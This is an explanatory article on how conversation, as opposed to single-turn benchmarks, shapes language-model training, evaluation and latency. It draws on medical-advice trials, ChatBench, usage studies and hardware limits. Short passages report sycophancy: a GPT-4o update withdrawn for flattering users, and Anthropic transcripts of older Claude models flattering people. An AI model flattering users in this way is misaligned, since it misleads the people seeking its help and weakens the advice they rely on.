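# How conversational use changes what language models must learn in pretraining and tuning

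## What does a conversation ask of a model that a benchmark does not?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini let people write or talk to such a model and get replies for as long as they like. By July 2025, ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists.

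Developers often compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking each answer. A model can do very well on these and still respond slowly on a phone call, or lose track of what the caller said five minutes ago. These problems come partly from how developers train the model and partly from what it receives as input when somebody talks to it.

### From predicting text to answering people

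A model reads and writes tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given any run of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. The weights are random when training starts, so the first predictions are no better than chance.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Software runs the model over a very large body of text, checks at each position how much probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and adjusts the weights to raise it. In symbols, training pushes down

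$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. If the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, that position adds about 0.7 to the total; if it gave it one in a hundred, about 4.6. Knowing grammar lowers the total. So does knowing facts, or how a talk between two people usually runs, and over enough text the model picks up a good deal of all of these.

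Pretraining produces a model that continues documents. Given a question, it may well continue with four more questions, since many documents are lists of questions. Tuning is all the later training that turns this model into an assistant, and Chatterji and colleagues describe the usual methods. In instruction tuning, the model still predicts tokens, but the text consists of requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, each reply gets a score called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score can come from a second model that developers trained to grade replies or, for something like a sum, from a program that checks the answer. Developers also use tuning to teach the model which requests to refuse.

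On one account, pretraining gives the model an internal representation of the world, and tuning builds the assistant's behaviour on top of it. If so, tuning for conversation depends on what pretraining has supplied. Written text contains plenty of dialogue but almost no record of timing, such as how long a pause lasted or who talked over whom. The simplest form of tuning uses examples with one request and one reply.

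Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a typical benchmark and one of the best known, is a large set of questions with known answers. A program compares the model's answers with the key, and the score is the share it got right. The test is single-turn, meaning the whole task sits in one message and the grader marks one reply. Another common method, which the website Chatbot Arena uses, is to show people two replies to the same message and count which one they prefer.

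### What the model receives at each turn

A turn is one message or spoken contribution, by the user or by the assistant. The model's weights stay fixed during a conversation and the model keeps no other record of what it wrote, so the product has to supply the history afresh every time. When a user presses send, the software puts together the system prompt (instructions from the developer, which the user normally doesn't see), every earlier message from both sides in order, and the new message. All of this is the model's context. At the user's $n$-th message it is

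$$c_n = (s, u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, \dots, u_n)$$

where $s$ is the system prompt, each $u$ is a message from the user and each $a$ a reply from the assistant. The model then writes $a_n$ one token at a time, and each token it writes joins the context for the next. Real products complicate this with search results, saved notes about the user and ways of trimming conversations that grow too long.

In a made-up example from Chatterji and colleagues, a user asks for three cultural activities to do with teens. The assistant lists some, starting with a museum visit, and the user replies "10 more". That last message is meaningless on its own, which is why the researchers attached up to ten earlier messages to each one when they sorted real ChatGPT messages by topic. The model can respond because its context contains the first request and its own list, which it has to reread to avoid repeating ideas.

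That list is now input, like the user's words. The model has no separate memory of writing it, and another model could have written it. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), researchers took real conversations in which older Claude models had flattered the user and gave part of each one to a newer model, which read the old replies as its own. They did this to make the test harder, because a Claude model tends to stay consistent with the conversation so far. They compare the task to steering a ship that is already moving. In ordinary use, a weak early reply can also make it harder for the model to answer well later, because every later reply builds on it.

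A single-turn test might phrase the same request as "List ten cultural activities to do with teenagers, leaving out museums, concerts and street-art tours." A grader would check that the list has ten different entries and that they suit teenagers. The model might write the same ten activities in both settings, but putting the request in a single message removes most of the ways the chat could have gone wrong.

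### What the single message leaves out

In a conversation, a model has to reply quickly, whereas a benchmark score is usually the same whether the answer took one second or ninety. Many models score better when they write reasoning tokens, which are intermediate text produced before the answer, but a parent planning a Saturday on the phone hears those ninety seconds as silence. A chat product therefore has to balance the quality of the answer against latency, the delay between the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. This is harder for voice systems because people also interrupt.

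Then suppose the parent adds, a message later, that one of the teenagers uses a wheelchair. A test author would have put that in the first line. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones. An ambiguous request has more than one possible meaning, and its wording shows this. An underspecified request has a clear meaning but lacks facts that the answer depends on, and its wording doesn't show that they are missing. The user often doesn't know what the model lacks. The model can assume, without saying so, that everyone can climb stairs, and that assumption then shapes every later turn. Asking would help, but *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study of chat logs in which humans were 15 times more likely than models to ask follow-up questions. The harm looks large, with the same paper reporting an average performance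 drop of 39% in simulated tests when a task unfolds over several turns.

Tuning also gives an assistant a character, such as being frank, patient and fairly formal. The model is unlikely to lose that character in one reply, but it also has to keep it over a three-hour conversation, as the context fills up with the user's mood and the model's own earlier replies. A character can also suit a single reply but not long-term use. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

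The same problem arises in safety, where the stakes are higher. Suppose the parent mentions, forty messages into planning the weekend, that one of the teenagers has stopped eating. A single-turn safety test would present that sentence alone, where it is hard to miss. In the chat it comes after an hour of cheerful talk about outings, and the model has to stop planning and respond to it. In other dangerous conversations, no single message is alarming because the user splits a harmful request into parts that look harmless.

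### How people use assistants

Single-turn tests would miss little if nearly everyone sent one message and left, and many people do. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of two turns, one question and one answer, in both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of chatbot logs that date back to 2023. The paper's own new collection has a median of eight turns. But its 1,058 participants came through Prolific, a site for paid research studies, and had ten-minute windows to chat about tasks of their own choosing, which probably made the conversations longer.

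*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counts pairs of a user message and a reply. In ShareChat, a collection of shared chats, the median is three pairs for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and one for Perplexity, an AI search service. The mean is 7.5 pairs for ChatGPT and 11.2 for Gemini. The shorter half of the ChatGPT conversations have at most three pairs each, so they contain at most a fifth of all the pairs, and the longer half must average about twelve or more. Most messages therefore belong to longer conversations, even though the typical conversation is short. People presumably share their more interesting chats, so the exact numbers may not carry over to everyday use.

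Private chat histories give a rough check on how long conversations run. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) draws on more than 1.1 million prompts from July to October 2025, shared by 2,626 US users of ChatGPT and Gemini. The prompts form about 395,000 conversations, an average of 2.8 prompts each. This average understates the length of sessions, because the researchers split those with more than ten prompts wherever the topic seemed to change.

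It is harder to count how often people leave something out. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* cites an experiment in which annotators were given a complete instruction and had to convey it through a chat window. They conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) measures vocabulary instead. In 30.1% of its commercial conversations, no single user message contained more than half of the conversation's distinct content words. The figure was 48.7% in PRISM, a 2024 dataset that pairs chat logs with surveys of the users. Among 187 commercial conversations with at least five user messages, the first message contained a median of 24.5% of the distinct content words, and the first five together contained 86.8%.

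New words can simply mean a new subject, so this alone is weak evidence of incomplete requests. But Jin and colleagues found that 57.0% of user messages extended or deepened the previous task, while 12.5% opened a completely new one. Excluding messages that began a conversation, about three quarters were extensions. Their participants also recorded their thoughts as they chatted. One asked for help preparing for a trip but did not mention being an anxious, inexperienced traveller. The assistant sent a standard checklist. The user found it generic and thought it overlooked the conference they were going to, but their next message only asked for a more structured breakdown.

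OpenAI publishes a monthly breakdown of a million messages from adults on individual ChatGPT plans. In September 2026, practical guidance made up 28.1% of these messages and writing 21.4%, Rijo reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026). Work accounted for 32.2%, down from 51.6% in July 2024. The sample probably understates business and technical use, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges, because it leaves out company accounts and OpenAI's coding agent. Public logs can show a very different mix of uses. Ma, Gero and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), classed most of 37,845 Australian WildChat conversations from April 2023 to July 2025 as work. Part of the difference arises because they counted academic tasks as work. Another part may come from the users, who got free chatbot access in return for their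 transcripts.

Estimates of personal and emotional talk run from about 2% to 15%, mostly because researchers count different things:

| Source | Sample | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages, May 2024 to June 2025 | relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% of messages |
| Anthropic | about 639,000 Claude conversations, March and April 2026 | asking what to do in one's own life, including health and career | about 6% of conversations |

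The figure from a panel of US adults falls between these two. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. It classes 22% of them as health and a fifth of those as emotional support, so emotional support makes up 4 to 5% of the total. The highest figure comes from a leaked internal OpenAI document, which put requests for life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. The New York Times reported this in November 2026, and Faisal summarises the report in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (2026). OpenAI has not released that number itself, so it deserves less weight.

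In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), the share of turns in which participants treated ChatGPT as a companion appears to have grown from 5.7% in May 2024 to 9.1% by mid-2025. Even the lowest share, 1.9%, comes to some 50 million messages a day at ChatGPT's June 2025 volume of about 2.6 billion daily messages.

### Simulated users and model judges

Testing a model in conversation requires someone to talk to it. People are slow and expensive, and each says something different, so researchers often use a simulated user, which is a language model that plays the human side, for instance with a goal and some facts to reveal gradually. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* is based on more than 200,000 simulated conversations, which would be hard to collect any other way. The weakness of simulated users is realism. Jin and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that found existing simulators biased and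 unfaithful.

Most conversations also lack an answer key, so researchers give the transcript to a model judge, which is a language model with written instructions for assigning a score or a label. The topic shares above come from this kind of labelling. When Ma and colleagues compared a model's labels with human ones on 100 conversations, agreement was 0.715 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade other Claude models, checked a small subset by hand and warned that the grader may miscategorise conversations. A judge from the same family may also miss the same things as the model it grades.

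## Do good benchmark scores make a good assistant?

Research teams at Google and OpenAI faced this question in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Google wanted a model that could hold a conversation, and OpenAI wanted one that would do what its customers asked. Both teams started with a large pretrained model and had to work out how to tell whether people would find it good.

### LaMDA and InstructGPT

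In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) describe how Google included conversation in pretraining. The training set had 1.56 trillion words and included 1.12 billion dialogues and nearly three billion documents. Google's previous chatbot, Meena, was trained on 40 billion words, all from dialogue.

Paid raters marked LaMDA's replies for quality, safety and groundedness. Quality was the average of three yes-or-no labels. The first was whether a reply was sensible, meaning that it made sense and didn't contradict anything said earlier. A trivial program can reach 70% on this label by replying "Ok" to statements and "I don't know" to questions, so raters also marked whether a reply was specific to the conversation and whether it was interesting. "Me too" is not specific enough as a reply to somebody who says they love Eurovision. A safe reply broke none of a written list of rules,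 such as a rule against harmful suggestions. Groundedness was the share of replies with claims about the outside world whose claims were supported by an authoritative source.

Google trained the model in three sizes, with 2, 8 and 137 billion weights. Quality rose with size even without tuning. Groundedness rose as well, perhaps because a larger model can memorise more obscure facts. Safety hardly changed. Thoppilan and colleagues expected this, since pretraining only teaches a model to match its source text, which contains both safe and unsafe talk.

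Tuning improved all of these measures. Crowdworkers held thousands of conversations with the model, other crowdworkers labelled its replies, and the model learned to predict the labels. It could then draft several replies to a message, discard any that it predicted to be unsafe, and send the one with the highest value of

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

To improve groundedness, the model learned to look things up before it answered. In one example, its first draft said the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, although he had stopped working before her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, it dropped the claim and mentioned her background in Japanese flower arranging instead. The tuned model's replies were sensible 92.3% of the time, and Thoppilan and colleagues thought that matching this through pretraining alone might require a model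 several orders of magnitude larger. Its groundedness reached 73.2%, still far below that of people with the same search tools.

The quality test was fairly close to a single-turn test, because its 1,477 dialogues had at most three turns and raters judged only the next reply.

Other researchers at the time were tuning models on benchmark tasks. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) introduced FLAN, a model tuned on more than 60 public datasets rewritten as instructions, such as asking whether a movie review is positive or negative. T0 was tuned on a similar collection. If skill at benchmark tasks made a good assistant, this kind of tuning should have worked very well.

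Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They tuned one copy of GPT-3, then OpenAI's large model, on FLAN's data and another on T0's. They built their own model, InstructGPT, from customers' requests, using contractors' replies and rankings. When the contractors compared two replies to a customer's request, they preferred InstructGPT's reply to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time.

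InstructGPT had an extra advantage in that comparison because it had been trained with reinforcement learning and the FLAN and T0 models had not. OpenAI's intermediate model, which had only instruction tuning on the contractors' replies, is a fairer baseline. The FLAN model still won just 29.8% of comparisons against it, and the T0 model won 26.8%, so most of the difference seems to come from the training examples.

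Ouyang and colleagues explain the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness by the difference between public datasets and what customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' requests, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. Public datasets consist mostly of classification and question answering because a program can mark the answers. They were also less varied than customers' requests.

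User preference and benchmark scores could move in opposite directions. Reinforcement learning made the model worse at several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, but contractors liked its replies more. Mixing some pretraining text back into the training reversed most of these declines. Contractors also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

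InstructGPT had an advantage because the test requests came from the same source as its training requests, though from different customers. The result also held on requests that people had written for the original GPT-3. But the contractors only judged the replies and didn't have to use them to make any decisions.

### When the public asks for medical advice

Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran the best-known experiment on that last step. They released it as a preprint in 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026), 1,298 people in the UK took part. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines.

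Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios. In one, which VentureBeat describes, a 20-year-old engineering student gets a crippling headache on a night out. The scenario includes a relevant symptom, pain when he looks down, along with a detail irrelevant to the diagnosis, that he has just finished some stressful exams. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, and needs to go to hospital at once. Participants read a scenario, talked to the chatbot as much as they liked, then named what might be wrong and chose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. A panel of physicians had already agreed on the right answers.

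The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models. The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* lists the results for each one:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of the models | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
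| People in the control group | 47.0% | about the same as with a chatbot |

People using a chatbot were worse at naming the condition than people using a search engine. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* quotes Mahdi as saying the difference is statistically meaningful.

Some of the loss came from what participants told the models. One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains after a takeaway but left out where the pain was. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant agreed. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes two others who were given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. One wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o sent them to the emergency room. The other called it "a terrible headache", mentioned a stiff neck and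 sensitivity to light, and was advised to rest in a dark room. The second message was vaguer, but a stiff neck with light sensitivity is a warning sign by itself, so part of the error was the model's.

GPT-4o named at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, VentureBeat reports, but at most 34.5% of people's final answers contained one. GPT-4o alone scored 94.7%, which suggests that about 29 points were lost because no relevant condition came up in the conversation, and about 31 more because people left it out of their final answers. A chatbot that lists several conditions gets credit if any one of them is right, so a person who has to choose among them will always look somewhat worse. Even so, people chose badly. The models offered 2.2 possible diagnoses on average, and people adopted about 1.33 of them, of which only around a third were correct. University of Oxford's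 *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes replies that mixed good and bad recommendations, which participants struggled to tell apart.

The three models' average of 94.9% for naming conditions on their own also slightly overstates how useful they are. Knowing the name of a disease matters less to a patient than knowing whether to call an ambulance, and the models alone averaged only 56.3% on choosing what to do. Llama 3 was the best of the three at naming conditions but the worst at this. People using the models scored about 12 points lower than the models alone on choosing what to do, and about 60 points lower on diagnosis. The first gap was smaller mainly because the models alone had scored lower to begin with.

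These results may not fully carry over to real patients, because the participants were healthy people acting out a script. Somebody in real pain might describe it better, or might be too unwell to type much. The researchers also used the models without the system prompt that a chat product would add, and did not test models that write reasoning tokens. So the exact percentages probably don't describe any product that people use now.

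Participants had the full scenario but didn't know which details mattered, and neither do most patients, so it would be unfair to blame all this on carelessness. In *Medical chatbots*, the biostatistician Lumley (2026) points out that doctors, lawyers and plumbers all have to learn what to ask people who aren't experts, and he sees no barrier in principle to a model learning it too. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, the referral letter and the doctor's questions were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66. A benchmark that supplies the whole case in the first message doesn't test whether a model can gather this information.

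### The same questions, asked by people

Medical advice is a hard case, and the Oxford participants could go wrong in many ways. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested a much simpler task in *ChatBench*. They took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from Massive Multitask Language Understanding and had people answer them with a chatbot's help. The 650 paid participants in the main study earned an extra ten cents for each right answer. They used either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and could type whatever they liked.

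Chang and colleagues first scored the models on the same questions that people answered with the models' help. They used the usual format, in which a model may reply only with the letter of an answer choice. These scores differed from the people's accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the models answer in their own words cut the difference to 10 points, so about half of it came from the test format rather than from users.

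The remaining mismatch differed between models. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when each model answered alone in free text. Its lead shrank to 9 points when people used the models, and to 5 when people had tried the question themselves first. A company choosing between the two on benchmark scores would expect a much bigger improvement from GPT-4o than its users would get.

Part of the reason is that GPT-4o started from a higher score, so it had more room to fall. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the person ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o had got right in all 50 solo attempts. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. Usually the person had asked a related and often ambiguous question instead of copying out the original. Some left out a number needed to solve a maths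 problem, for instance.

People also sometimes caught the models' mistakes, especially Llama's, since it made more of them. People using Llama did better than the model alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%, while people using GPT-4o did better on 15% and worse on 57%. Across individual questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy alone and people's accuracy with it was about 0.45. If the conversation had made no difference, the correlation would have been around 0.9, falling short of 1 only because of random variation.

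Unlike the Oxford participants, these people did better overall with the chatbot. With its help, they corrected 54% of the answers they had got wrong by themselves and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Their task was easier to hand over, though, because they could paste in the whole question, and choosing from four options made a correct answer in the chat hard to overlook. Even so, only 34% of conversations went as the benchmark assumes, with the person passing on the question nearly word for word, the model answering, and the person submitting that answer.

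### Do simulated users predict real ones?

In the Oxford study, Bean and colleagues also tested the same chatbots with simulated users. They told a language model that it was a patient, gave it the scenario, and asked it to use lay language, keep its messages short and leave out any medical knowledge of its own. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, VentureBeat reports, compared with at most 34.5% for people. Accuracy was lower than when the chatbots received a complete case description, but the drop was only a little over half as large as it was with people.

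More worryingly, ChatBench reports that a simulated user predicted real people's accuracy less well than giving the model the full question in one message, with no user. Chang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to act as a participant, and its success on each question correlated with real people's at 0.41 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.39 for those with Llama. The single-message test reached 0.49 and 0.61. The simulated participant made too few human mistakes, so far too many questions came out with perfect scores.

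Tuning the simulator on real conversations about 237 of the questions raised its correlation on the remaining questions to 0.63 and 0.65. This is a clear gain over the single message for GPT-4o but a small one for Llama, and it required thousands of human conversations.

Later work moved from quiz questions to customer service, where the user wants something done, such as changing an order. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative and rarely frustrated or ambiguous, so assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated customers also gave more positive feedback. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for a similar comparison. They found that simulated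 users made assistants look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too weak on the hardest ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American English.

Scores may be inflated more for some models than for others, in which case developers can't rely on the ranking either. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) deliberately made a simulated user give kinder feedback to one chosen assistant. This changed the assistants' scores and ranks, and none of four existing sets of checks for simulators detected the favouritism. Such favouritism could also arise by accident, because language models sometimes prefer text from their own family.

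The 39% average drop on tasks spread over several turns was also measured with simulated users. If simulated users are usually too helpful, the drop may be larger with real people. Seshadri and colleagues' results on the hardest tasks make this less certain.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Benchmarks measure knowledge that an assistant needs. A model can't diagnose a disease it doesn't know, however good the questioning is, and GPT-4o stayed ahead of Llama in ChatBench when people used the models. Users also benefit from that knowledge when they know what to do with it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students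 with a model identified the disease and none of the others did. Most of the Oxford participants had no medical training, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

The models in the Oxford study were also the state of the art in late 2024, and much has changed since. OpenAI told The New York Times, in a report carried by The Star, that its current models handle health questions far better and are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Both claims rest on the company's own data. One of the Oxford authors, a GP, writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

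Both may be partly right. In July 2026, for *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They wrote four patients whose first messages were short and vague, such as a misspelt one about throwing up and maybe having food poisoning. Eight of the 12 first replies asked at least three questions relevant to how urgent the problem was, which fits OpenAI's account. But nine of the 12 also gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything. A patient who feels sick may well read that advice and never reach the questions at the end of the reply.

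A short system prompt that told the models to ask first reduced those nine to zero. It did much less to improve which questions they asked. The vomiting patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin dose, which makes this an emergency. Without the prompt, none of the three models asked about long-term illness or regular medication in its first reply; with the prompt, only one did. The demonstration used four scripts, each run once per model and condition, so the counts are only a rough guide.

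A larger test, *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It used 500 cases from medical conversations and similar sources, and revealed each patient's information step by step. At every step the model had to decide what the patient should do now, and sometimes the right response was to ask for more information first. A short prompt improved 10 of the 11 models. Even with the prompt, when the right response was to ask, the models did so in only 33.5% of replies. They tended to recommend care too early.

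Specialised medical training doesn't seem to help models notice missing information. *PSEBench* (2026) tests how well models judge healthcare safety incidents against a written policy, sometimes with facts missing. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave highly accurate verdicts but behaved inconsistently when they had to handle the case interactively. Strong open models such as DeepSeek-R1 came close to mid-tier closed models on verdicts but did far worse at noticing missing information, with scores as low as 36.5%. The three models with extra medical training ranked near the bottom overall, and noticing missing information was one of their weakest skills.

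Some of the failures in such tests come from how the tests present the case. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-ran part of an earlier study of urgent cases on five leading models, with and without the exam-like scaffolding of the original prompts, and found that the format affected how often the models appeared to fail. ChatBench found a similar effect when it stopped requiring models to answer with a single letter.

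Written cases also leave out the other half of the Oxford loss, where people had the right diagnosis on the screen and didn't use it, because measuring that takes real people. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues at Google, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 802 US adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some talked to a chatbot with minimal instructions. Others used an assistant built on the same model that followed fixed steps. It gathered the person's medical background, explained what to expect, helped them rank their questions for the doctor and wrote a summary. Medical safety was high in every group, and people benefited more from the structured version. Both versions would have had the same benchmark scores, since the underlying model was the same. But every participant used a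 chatbot, so the trial doesn't show whether people now do better with one than with a search engine, and preparing questions for a doctor is easier than deciding whether to see one.

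## How fast must a reply come, and what does speed demand of pretraining?

People answer one another very quickly. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009) compared ten languages, some from small indigenous communities and others with many millions of speakers. Speakers of all ten avoided talking over each other and kept the silence between turns short. According to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, the average gap before answers to yes-or-no questions in the study's films of everyday talk was 208 milliseconds, with Japanese speakers fastest at about 7 and Danish speakers slowest at about 469. A later study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average of 59 milliseconds.

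These gaps are too short for people to wait for silence and then think of something to say. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, point out that preparing even one word takes 600 milliseconds or more. Noticing that the other person has stopped takes about 200 milliseconds, and choosing between two ready-made answers takes another 350. Yet 70 to 82% of replies start within 500 milliseconds, so people must prepare their replies while they are still listening. Most chat models, by contrast, start work only when the user's turn is over.

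Long gaps also carry meaning, because silences of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before unwelcome answers, such as refusals. Levinson and Torreira describe a caller who asks whether somebody will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence, and says "Probably not" himself.

### How long will people wait for a chatbot?

People are more patient with software than with each other. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), people talked to characters in a virtual shop, hotel and museum, who answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Longer delays made the experience worse, especially beyond four seconds. Replies seemed to come sooner when the character touched its chin and said something like "Hmm, let's see...", but a loading icon with a sound made no significant difference. Even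 the shortest delay was several times the usual gap between turns in human conversation, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people would have liked a faster reply even more.

In text, a very short wait can make people rate a reply lower. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 US adults did writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, and the software held back the first token for 2, 9 or 20 seconds. On a seven-point scale, people rated the replies 5.76 for thoughtfulness after two seconds, 6.09 after nine and 6.11 after twenty. They also rated the replies slightly more useful after nine seconds than after two. The same model wrote all the replies, so the wait itself seems to have changed the ratings. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking.

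The differences are small, at about a third of a point. The researchers also paid participants to finish three tasks, which gave them a financial reason to stay. A person with a real question can close the window or not come back the next day. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people judge a reply after waiting than of how long they will choose to wait.

### Where the time goes

The time until a reply is complete is roughly

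$$T = T_{\text{first}} + n\,t$$

where $T_{\text{first}}$ is the time to the first token, $n$ is the number of tokens in the reply and $t$ is the time per token. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, $t$ was 40 milliseconds, so a 300-token reply took 12 seconds to appear once it had started. People can read along during those seconds. In a voice conversation, $t$ matters less after the reply has started, because people speak only two or three words a second and a model can easily keep ahead of the voice. The silence before the first word matters much more.

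Part of the wait before a reply begins is the time the model takes to process its input. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) divide a model's work into prefill, which processes the input, and decode, which writes the reply. Prefill handles all the input tokens at once, but each token still requires arithmetic. Since the product sends the whole conversation to the model at every turn, the work before the reply's first token grows as the conversation does, and search results and documents add to it.

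The main remedy is to store part of the model's work. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer has a step called attention, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it. For every token $i$, the layer computes a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, both lists of numbers. It also computes a query $q$ for the token it is working on, compares the query with all the keys so far, and takes a weighted average of the values:

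$$\sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key. Each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, so its key and value stay the same when new text arrives. The server can keep them in memory, in a key-value cache, and process only the new message at the next turn. If each of ten exchanges adds 500 tokens, the model processes 5,000 tokens over the conversation with the cache, compared with about 27,500 if it reprocessed the whole conversation at each turn.

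The cache takes up scarce memory, though, and grows with every token. A server may drop an inactive user's cache and then have to process the whole chat again when they return. Trimming or editing an early message also makes everything cached after that point useless. Many users of one product have the same system prompt, and *PAT* (2025) describes a way to serve several requests at a time while reading the cached state for such a shared opening from memory only once.

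Writing is slow for a different reason: the model can't start on a token until it has chosen the previous one, and for each token the chip has to read all the weights in use from memory. It does only about two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition, but could do far more in the time the read takes. *PAT* puts the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data, at 139 operations per byte for Nvidia's V100 chip and 312 for its newer B200. When a model writes for one person, most of the arithmetic hardware therefore sits idle. Ma and Patterson report that from 2012 to 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that bandwidth, not peak arithmetic speed, determines how many tokens a second a model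 can write.

### An example with one user

A lower limit on the time per token follows from this:

$$t \approx \frac{\text{parameters in use} \times \text{bytes per parameter}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}$$

Suppose each of the model's parameters, or weights, takes up one byte (eight bits) and the memory can deliver 8 terabytes a second. That rate is in the range of current hardware. The figures in Ma and Patterson imply a maximum of about 10 terabytes a second for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and 16 for the Rubin chips of 2026.

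| Parameters read per token | Time per token | 300-token reply | 1,000 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 1.5 ms | 0.45 s | 1.5 s |
| 276 billion | 34.5 ms | 10.4 s | 34.5 s |

Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* describes a voice model that has 276 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion for any one token. The company says its larger pretrained models are currently too slow to serve in live conversation.

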